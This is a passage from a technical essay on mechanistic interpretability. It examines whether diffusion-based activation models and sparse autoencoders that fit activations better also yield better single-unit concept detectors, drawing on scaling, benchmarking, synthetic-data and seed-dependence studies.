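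### Deeper models get more attempts

The scaling experiment used a smaller search than the comparison between kinds of unit. Luo and colleagues kept only the unit with the largest gap in each block, rather than 512 candidates, and then chose among these units by validation AUC as before. A GLP with 24 blocks therefore had 24 candidates for each concept, while one with three blocks had three.

The best of 24 will usually beat the best of three, even if the candidates are equally good on average. Suppose that for a given concept, the true AUCs of the candidates vary from block to block along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. If they are independent, the expected advantage of the best one is:

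| Blocks | Best candidate, in standard deviations above average | Advantage in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.038 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.049 |
| 24 | 1.95 | 0.058 |

The 24-block GLP would score 0.033 higher than the three-block one. A held-out test set wouldn't remove this advantage, because the differences between candidates are real. The score would also rise fairly smoothly with each doubling of depth, so on a plot it could easily look like a scaling trend.

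The standard deviation of 0.03 is a guess, and candidates in neighbouring blocks probably resemble one another, which would make the effect smaller. The claim that better fit produces better units depends on whether a deeper GLP helps by fitting better or by offering more units, though the difference matters little to someone who just wants a good detector. A fairer comparison would score the same number of blocks from each GLP, spaced evenly from first to last.

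### Tracking units back through training

Within a single training run, the number of blocks stays the same, so extra candidates can't explain a rising score. But these comparisons have a different problem, which is that Luo and colleagues used the last checkpoint as the reference for picking candidates. Their brief description most likely means that they chose the candidates at that checkpoint and then scored the same units at earlier ones.

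This could make earlier checkpoints look worse than they are. Suppose that halfway through training, the best unit for baseball is unit 10, with an AUC of 0.80. By the end, unit 10 responds to something else, and the best unit is unit 57, also with an AUC of 0.80. If unit 57 scored only 0.60 at the halfway point, tracking it would show an improvement from 0.60 to 0.80, even though the GLP's best baseball unit was just as good halfway through.

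The size of this effect depends on how much units change roles during training. If they take on their final roles early and then only become sharper, choosing them at the end does little harm. Repeating the search at every checkpoint would show how large the effect is without any new training.

Neither problem alone can account for both patterns, though the two together might. Tracking units backwards can't make a deep GLP's final checkpoint look better than a shallow one's, and extra blocks can't make a single GLP appear to improve during training.

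The dense probes used every unit in a block at each checkpoint, so they had no candidate units to track. Their improvement within a run should therefore reflect a real change in what the GLP computes. Training probably improves the units to some extent, but it is unclear how much of the published single-unit trend is due to that.

### A lower loss may not be the cause

Even if the trend survived all these corrections, the units might improve because of something else that changes along with the loss. During a run, the GLP sees more data and its weights move further from their starting values. Across GLPs of different sizes, the number of blocks and parameters also changes. Any score that rises steadily with one of these will also correlate strongly with the loss.

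Having many checkpoints doesn't solve this, because checkpoints from the same run are similar to one another, and those in the comparison across sizes come from just four depths. A smooth curve through dozens of points can therefore come from very few independent training runs. Training each size several times from different random seeds would show how much of the difference between sizes is due to chance.

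Models with the same loss can also have very different units, and a small change is enough to spoil a good detector. A meta-neuron's value is a gate multiplied by a weighted sum of the inputs, a·z. The unit multiplies this value by an output direction and adds the result to the running vector. We can replace this unit with two that have the same gate and output direction but use the sums (a + c)·z and −c·z. When the block adds their outputs, the terms with c cancel, so the GLP computes exactly what it did before.

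If a·z detects baseball and c·z responds to legal documents, then the original unit was a good baseball detector, but the first new unit responds to both baseball and law, and the second only to law. The loss is unchanged. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce such a wasteful pair, but the example shows that a better fit can lead to better units only if training tends to produce tidy arrangements.

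It is useful to compare checkpoints of different-sized models at the same loss. For example, a small GLP trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly might both have a loss of 0.90. If only the loss matters, their best units should score about the same, provided the search considers the same number of candidates from each. If the larger GLP still scores higher, its depth or size is affecting the units in a way the loss doesn't capture.

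### What the protein models add

Hinjos and Urcelay also measured how fit improves with scale. For the 8-million-parameter protein model, they trained GLPs with 3, 6, 12 and 24 blocks, each on both 100 million and 500 million activations. The loss fell from 1.017 for the smallest run to 0.835 for the largest. All eight results lay close to one curve when plotted against compute, so it made little difference to the loss whether extra compute went into more blocks or more data.

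Hinjos and Urcelay report an exponent of about 0.056, compared with 0.169 for the Llama GLPs, and conclude that the loss falls faster with compute in the language model. Most of that difference seems to come from the loss floor. The smallest and largest protein runs differ by a factor of 36 in compute, and their losses imply an exponent of 0.055 if the floor is zero, but 0.13 if it is 0.52, as in the Llama law. Hinjos and Urcelay acknowledge that their range of compute is too narrow to estimate a floor and that their fit is only descriptive.

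Doubling compute lowers the protein loss by about 4%. Under the Llama law, it lowers the loss by about 6% at 10^17 operations and 3.5% at 2 × 10^19. These rates are fairly similar, and the protein study supports the finding that fit improves predictably with compute.

It also shows that two measures of fit can disagree. These are five of the eight runs, with the Fréchet distance divided by its floor, the distance between two samples of real activations:

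| Blocks | Training activations | Meta-neurons | Loss | Fréchet distance ÷ floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 million | 3,840 | 1.017 | 4.47 |
| 24 | 100 million | 30,720 | 0.924 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 500 million | 3,840 | 0.946 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 500 million | 7,680 | 0.902 | 3.31 |
| 24 | 500 million | 30,720 | 0.835 | 2.42 |

The 24-block GLP trained on less data has a lower loss than the three-block GLP trained on more, but it generates less realistic activations as measured by the Fréchet distance. A claim that one model fits better therefore has to specify the measure. Luo and colleagues fitted their trend to the loss, and the trend might look different if fitted to the Fréchet distance.

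Hinjos and Urcelay probed only one GLP for each host, the one with 24 blocks, so they didn't retest whether units improve as a GLP fits better. No other published study appears to have done so.

Comparing their two hosts can't show whether better fit gives better units. The best meta-neurons scored higher on the larger host, even though that host's GLP fits worse relative to its floor (3.86 times the floor, against 2.42 for the smaller host). The higher scores more likely come from the larger host representing proteins better than from the worse fit, since SAE latents and residual coordinates also scored higher there. Gurnee and colleagues, who used no activation model, likewise found that larger language models concentrate some concepts in fewer neurons. Llama 8B's higher score than Llama 1B's could also come from the larger host, so it isn't evidence about fit.

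The protein runs would allow a much better test on a single host. The six-block GLP trained on 500 million activations fits better by both measures than the 24-block GLP trained on 100 million, but has only a quarter as many meta-neurons. If better fit produces better units, the six-block GLP should have the better ones, even though there are fewer to search. If the 24-block GLP scored higher, its extra depth or larger pool of units would be the more likely explanation for the trend Luo and colleagues found.

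## Testing whether units improve as a sparse autoencoder fits better

Researchers have tested whether units improve with fit much more thoroughly for SAEs than for GLPs. They have trained hundreds of SAEs on the same activations and compared how well each one reconstructs them with how well its latents match concepts. SAEs that reconstruct better often match concepts better too, but this depends a lot on what improved the fit.

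### Explained variance and its price

The usual measure of an SAE's fit is explained variance:

1 − (average squared reconstruction error)/(average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 3, the explained variance is 0.7. An SAE that always output the mean would score 0.

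An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly if L0, the average number of active latents, is not limited. For an activation with 2,048 coordinates, it could use two latents per coordinate, one for positive values and one for the size of negative values. It would have 4,096 latents, an L0 of about 2,048 and an explained variance of 1, but its latents would be as arbitrary as the coordinates. Researchers therefore plot reconstruction against L0 and call one SAE better than another if it reconstructs more accurately at the same L0.

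The number of latents also affects how well an SAE fits. Gao and colleagues fitted a scaling law to SAEs trained on GPT-4's activations. By that law, an SAE with 131,072 latents, 32 of them active, explains about 58% of the variance. Increasing the number of active latents to 128 raises this to 66%, and keeping 32 active but increasing the total to 16.8 million instead raises it to 70%.

Another measure, loss recovered, compares how much the host's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation with how much it rises when zeros replace it. Suppose the loss is normally 2.50, rises to 10.00 with zeros, and rises to 2.65 with the reconstruction. The SAE then recovers 7.35 of the 7.50 increase, or 98%. Zeros raise the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison, so a high score does not show that the reconstruction is nearly perfect. Gao and colleagues'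 largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but the loss with the SAE in place was what one would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

### The first results with single-latent probes

Gao and colleagues pointed out that people want an SAE for its latents, not its reconstructions, so they also scored SAEs on 61 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they fitted a separate logistic probe to each latent and recorded the lowest cross-entropy loss among the probes. This loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. A probe that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, and a perfect probe has a loss of 0.

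On GPT-2 small, SAEs with more latents generally had a lower probe loss. As the number of active latents increased, the loss first fell and then rose. It was high at 512 active latents, close to the activation's 768 dimensions, where many latents were active on a large share of tokens. Reconstruction is easiest there, so even in these early results, a better fit could come with worse single-latent detectors.

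On GPT-4, the probe loss improved throughout training, although the training does not use the probe tasks. It was also lower than the best residual coordinates' loss of 0.600. For the SAE with 16 million latents, however, the improvement began only after about 10 billion tokens.

As with GLPs, some of the benefit of size may come from having more units to search, but that can't explain the improvement within a single run. Gao and colleagues also called the measure "quite noisy" and said it rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

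In sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on different layers of GPT-2 small, reconstruction got worse from layer to layer until near the end, but probe loss was lower in the later layers. This is probably because later layers represent more abstract properties, which are also harder to reconstruct. So fit and concept scores should be compared only between SAEs trained on the same layer of the same host model.

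### What SAEBench found

Karvonen and colleagues made that comparison in SAEBench with seven SAE designs, at three widths and at L0 values from 20 to about 1,000. The SAEs for each host saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably bring better scores on concepts:

| What varied | Reconstruction | Probing with one latent |
|---|---|---|
| Design, in the usual range of L0 | BatchTopK best; Matryoshka fifth of seven at low L0; ReLU worst | Matryoshka best or close to it |
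| Design, at L0 above 200 | Most designs about equal; ReLU still behind | ReLU with 65,000 latents best of all |
| Width | Wider is better | Wider is worse in an early layer, mixed in later ones |
| Training length | Longer is better | Most of the gain comes in the first 50 million tokens |

The width result comes from an earlier round of tests, which Karvonen and colleagues published in December 2024. They have since revised some other findings from that round, so the width result deserves less weight than the rest.

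Karvonen and colleagues say that probing scores fell within a narrow range and differed little between designs, widths or levels of sparsity. Chanin later found that this probing test is noisy when it uses a single latent, so it could have missed a weak link between fit and probing scores. A missed link explains the ReLU result less easily, because the design with the worst reconstruction ranked first.

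All the SAEs clearly beat single residual coordinates, which scored 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. But in Luo and colleagues' comparison, SAE latents did no better than coordinates, perhaps because reading only the last token puts sparse latents at a disadvantage. So whether SAE training improves on raw coordinates depends partly on how one reads the units.

Matryoshka SAEs had the clearest advantage of any design, scoring best on five of the eight measures at moderate L0. The smallest of their nested subsets has too few latents to include narrow ones, so general concepts tend to keep their own latents. However, the design makes reconstruction from the full set slightly worse.

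Chanin advises against using two of those five measures, so the case for Matryoshka SAEs is somewhat weaker than it looks. But tests on artificial activations with known features support it. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each. The latents of Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features most closely, both in direction and in when they were active, even though these SAEs explained less of the variance.

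In Matching Pursuit SAEs, a more powerful way of computing the latents improved the fit but made the latents worse. These SAEs choose their active latents one at a time, by taking the latent that best fits the activation, subtracting its contribution, and repeating with what is left. This makes better use of any given set of latents, but the SAEs reconstructed well by fitting the accidental overlaps between feature directions instead of learning the features.

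### When a better fit costs nothing

Transcoders show that fit and interpretability can also improve together. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it reads the input of a host MLP and predicts that MLP's output. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output:

output ≈ W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* compares all three on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents and 32 active. Detection is an automated interpretability score.

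| | Rise in the host's loss | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.10% | 70.2% |
| Transcoder | 1.23% | 78.7% |
| Skip transcoder | 0.73% | 80.9% |

Most of the gain in detection appears between the first two rows, where the fit gets slightly worse. So changing the task seems to improve the descriptions, while adding the linear path improves the fit. That path can carry whatever a linear map predicts without involving any latent, which may be why adding it doesn't reduce interpretability.

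The probing results are less favourable. These are for three layers of Gemma-2-2B:

| Layer | Explained variance, SAE | Explained variance, skip transcoder | Probing, SAE | Probing, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.5% | 67.1% | 71.5% | 70.6% |
| 14 | 17.0% | 72.4% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| 18 | 20.9% | 81.7% | 78.9% | 75.2% |

Explained variance roughly quadrupled, but probing accuracy fell slightly. On Pythia-160M, skip transcoders probed better than SAEs in five of six layers, and the results for Llama 1B were mixed. Some of these differences may come from the information available to each method, since an SAE reads the MLP's output and a transcoder reads its input. Even so, a much better fit did not consistently improve the detection of labelled concepts.

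*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two tasks on an MLP with known units, built so that every output is a combination of a few vectors out of 8,192. An SAE with 8,192 latents could represent those vectors exactly, but transcoders did better on every measure, at every sparsity level and with every sparsity method tested. An SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce as input, so it only needs to find some sparse encoding of it. A transcoder has to predict that vector from the MLP's input, which requires learning which inputs activate each unit as well as what each unit adds to the output.

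### How the wrong L0 rewards the wrong latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, explain one way better reconstruction can make latents worse. If L0 is lower than the number of features actually present, an SAE reconstructs better by mixing features that tend to occur together.

Suppose baseball and statistics are two features at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that 100 texts contain them as follows: 20 have both, 15 have only baseball, 15 have only statistics and 50 have neither. An SAE has two latents but may use only one per text. Compare latents that point along the true features with a pair in which the baseball latent leans towards statistics, (0.8, 0.6):

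| Texts | Number | Squared error each, true latents | Squared error each, mixed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Only baseball | 15 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Only statistics | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total error | | 20 | 6.2 |

With the true latents, the SAE loses one feature in every text that has both. The mixed latent captures nearly all of both features but adds a small error on texts about baseball alone. Training would therefore move the SAE away from the true latents.

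The mixed latent is also less robust to noise. Before the sparsity step, the true latent has a value of 1 on a text about only baseball and 0 on a text about only statistics. The mixed latent has values of 0.8 and 0.6, so a little noise would make the two texts hard to distinguish.

If the SAE is allowed to use two latents per text, training no longer favors the mixed pair, because the true latents reconstruct every text perfectly. The mixed pair has a total error of at least 5.4, since removing the unwanted statistics component from a baseball text would require a negative activation.

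Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw the same thing in trained SAEs. They made artificial activations from five features, with two present on average, and started an SAE at the correct solution. When they trained it with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2, the SAE moved away from that solution, and the latents for four of the features each picked up part of the fifth feature, which tended to occur with the other four. When the fifth feature tended to be absent when the others were present, their latents picked up a negative amount of it.

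A larger test used 50 features, with an average of 11 present at a time. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the right directions had 4.88. A researcher comparing their errors at the same L0 would have rejected the correct one. Every latent in the trained SAE was affected by mixing at this L0. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct.

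Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real host. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it by multiplying activations by the SAE's decoder directions. If each latent stands for one feature, most of these products should be close to zero, because most features are absent from any given text. Latents that mix features give larger products. In the artificial data, a score based on these products was lowest at the true L0.

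They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Sparse probing on the 113 tasks worked best at an L0 of around 200, close to the value their score suggested was correct. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so if this is right, their latents are more mixed than necessary.

The evidence from real language models is weaker than that from artificial data. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the score had a long, shallow minimum, and the L0 it suggests agrees with the probing results only if it is taken at the bend just before the score rises sharply. A higher L0 could also help probing simply because a latent is then less likely to be zero on the token where the probe reads it. A single L0 may not suit every latent either, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to have become cleaner while others had become more mixed.

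### Good reconstruction with most features missing

SAEs can fail even when L0 is right, so a wrong L0 can't be the whole explanation. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with an average of 20 present in each activation. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. The features occurred independently, so there were no correlations to exploit either.

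In one version, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to TopK's stricter rule, which fixes the number of active latents for each activation and so allows fewer other solutions.

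In the other version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as in real text. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. A researcher could not have detected this difference from the fit alone.

Nearly all the features that the SAEs recovered were common. The distribution that the study used implies that the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the features without missing much of the variance. This is a problem for anyone looking for rare concepts, but single-unit probes might not show it, because their labelled concepts are often fairly common.

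This space is also very crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 features of strength 1 produce interference of about 0.45 on the readout of an absent feature. With a threshold of 1, around 40 absent features would pass, along with about half of the 20 that are present. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but nobody knows how many features share them, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, TopK's success shows that the directions could be learned, at least when all features were equally common.

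Even the two artificial tests rank the designs differently. Matryoshka SAEs, which did best in *SynthSAEBench*, are among the designs that fail here. The only result common to both tests is that explained variance is a poor guide to which SAE has found the features.

### Different latents from different seeds

If a good fit determined the latents, two SAEs trained with the same settings should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights, so there is little reason to expect one to fit much better than the other.

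The study paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize their average similarity. It counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both produced that pair, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in the other eight.

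Unshared latents tended to have worse descriptions, but some were easy to interpret. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words. A researcher with a label for that concept could have found a good detector in one SAE but perhaps not in the other.

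How much two SAEs agree also depends on how one improves their fit. Training for longer made them more alike. Adding latents or allowing more of them to be active improves reconstruction but made the SAEs less alike. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which usually reconstruct better.

The unshared latents may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. The stable latents contributed most to reconstruction and to the host model's predictions. The unstable ones each had little effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

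They also found that unstable latents can reflect something real. In artificial data where a feature filled a small subspace instead of a single direction, different runs found the same subspace but divided it differently. This could happen with the circle of weekdays. One SAE might have a latent centred on Monday, and another might have a latent centred between Monday and Tuesday. The two SAEs could reconstruct the circle equally well, but only the first would do well on a probe for Monday.

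### Which of these problems a diffusion model shares

A GLP has no L0 constraint, so it can use any number of meta-neurons for each activation. It therefore doesn't have to combine baseball and statistics in one unit to keep fewer units active. Absorption also comes from the pressure to keep few latents active, so a GLP doesn't have that reason for absorption either.

A GLP also can't reach a low loss by copying its noisy input, whereas an SAE can copy its clean input if enough latents are active. This makes a GLP more like a transcoder, which has to predict an output it isn't given. So there is reason to hope that a lower diffusion loss is more meaningful than higher explained variance. But a transcoder still has a sparse layer, and its good results may depend on that layer.

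Correlated features remain a problem for a GLP in a different form. If baseball and statistics often occur together, a noisy sign of one is evidence for the other, and the best prediction has to use it. Suppose the two features in the earlier 100 texts are standardised and noise is added. At a noise level of t = 0.1, the best linear estimate of baseball gives the statistics reading about 0.5% as much weight as the baseball reading. At t = 0.5, it gives 18% as much.

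A GLP could compute the two features in separate units and combine them only at the end, so this doesn't force any single meta-neuron to mix them. In an SAE with too low an L0, the latents themselves have to mix the features. Still, a GLP's loss doesn't reward keeping the features apart. The incentive to combine them is also much stronger at t = 0.5, the noise level where Luo and colleagues found their clearest link between loss and probing scores.

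GLPs should neglect rare features almost as much as sparse autoencoders do, because both minimise an average squared error. If a concept is present on one token in 10,000, recognising it would lower a GLP's loss of 0.76 by less than 0.0001, even if that removed the whole error on those tokens. Under the scaling law for Llama 1B, the losses of the smallest and largest GLPs differ by about 0.09, and the loss could fall by that much with no progress on most rare concepts.

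Seed dependence could well be worse in a GLP than in an SAE. An SAE's latents are the only route from its input to its output, and each adds a fixed direction to the reconstruction, which limits how far two good solutions can differ. Meta-neurons are inside a deep network that has many ways to compute the same output. The Matching Pursuit result is another reason for caution, since there too a more flexible computation improved the fit without finding better features.

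Researchers could measure this by training two GLPs from different seeds and pairing their meta-neurons, as Paulo and Belrose did with latents. They would have to pair meta-neurons that respond similarly to the same texts, because the internal directions of two deep networks aren't directly comparable. If the best baseball unit in one GLP had a close partner in the other, and such pairs became more common as the loss fell, that would be good evidence that a better fit makes the units themselves more definite.
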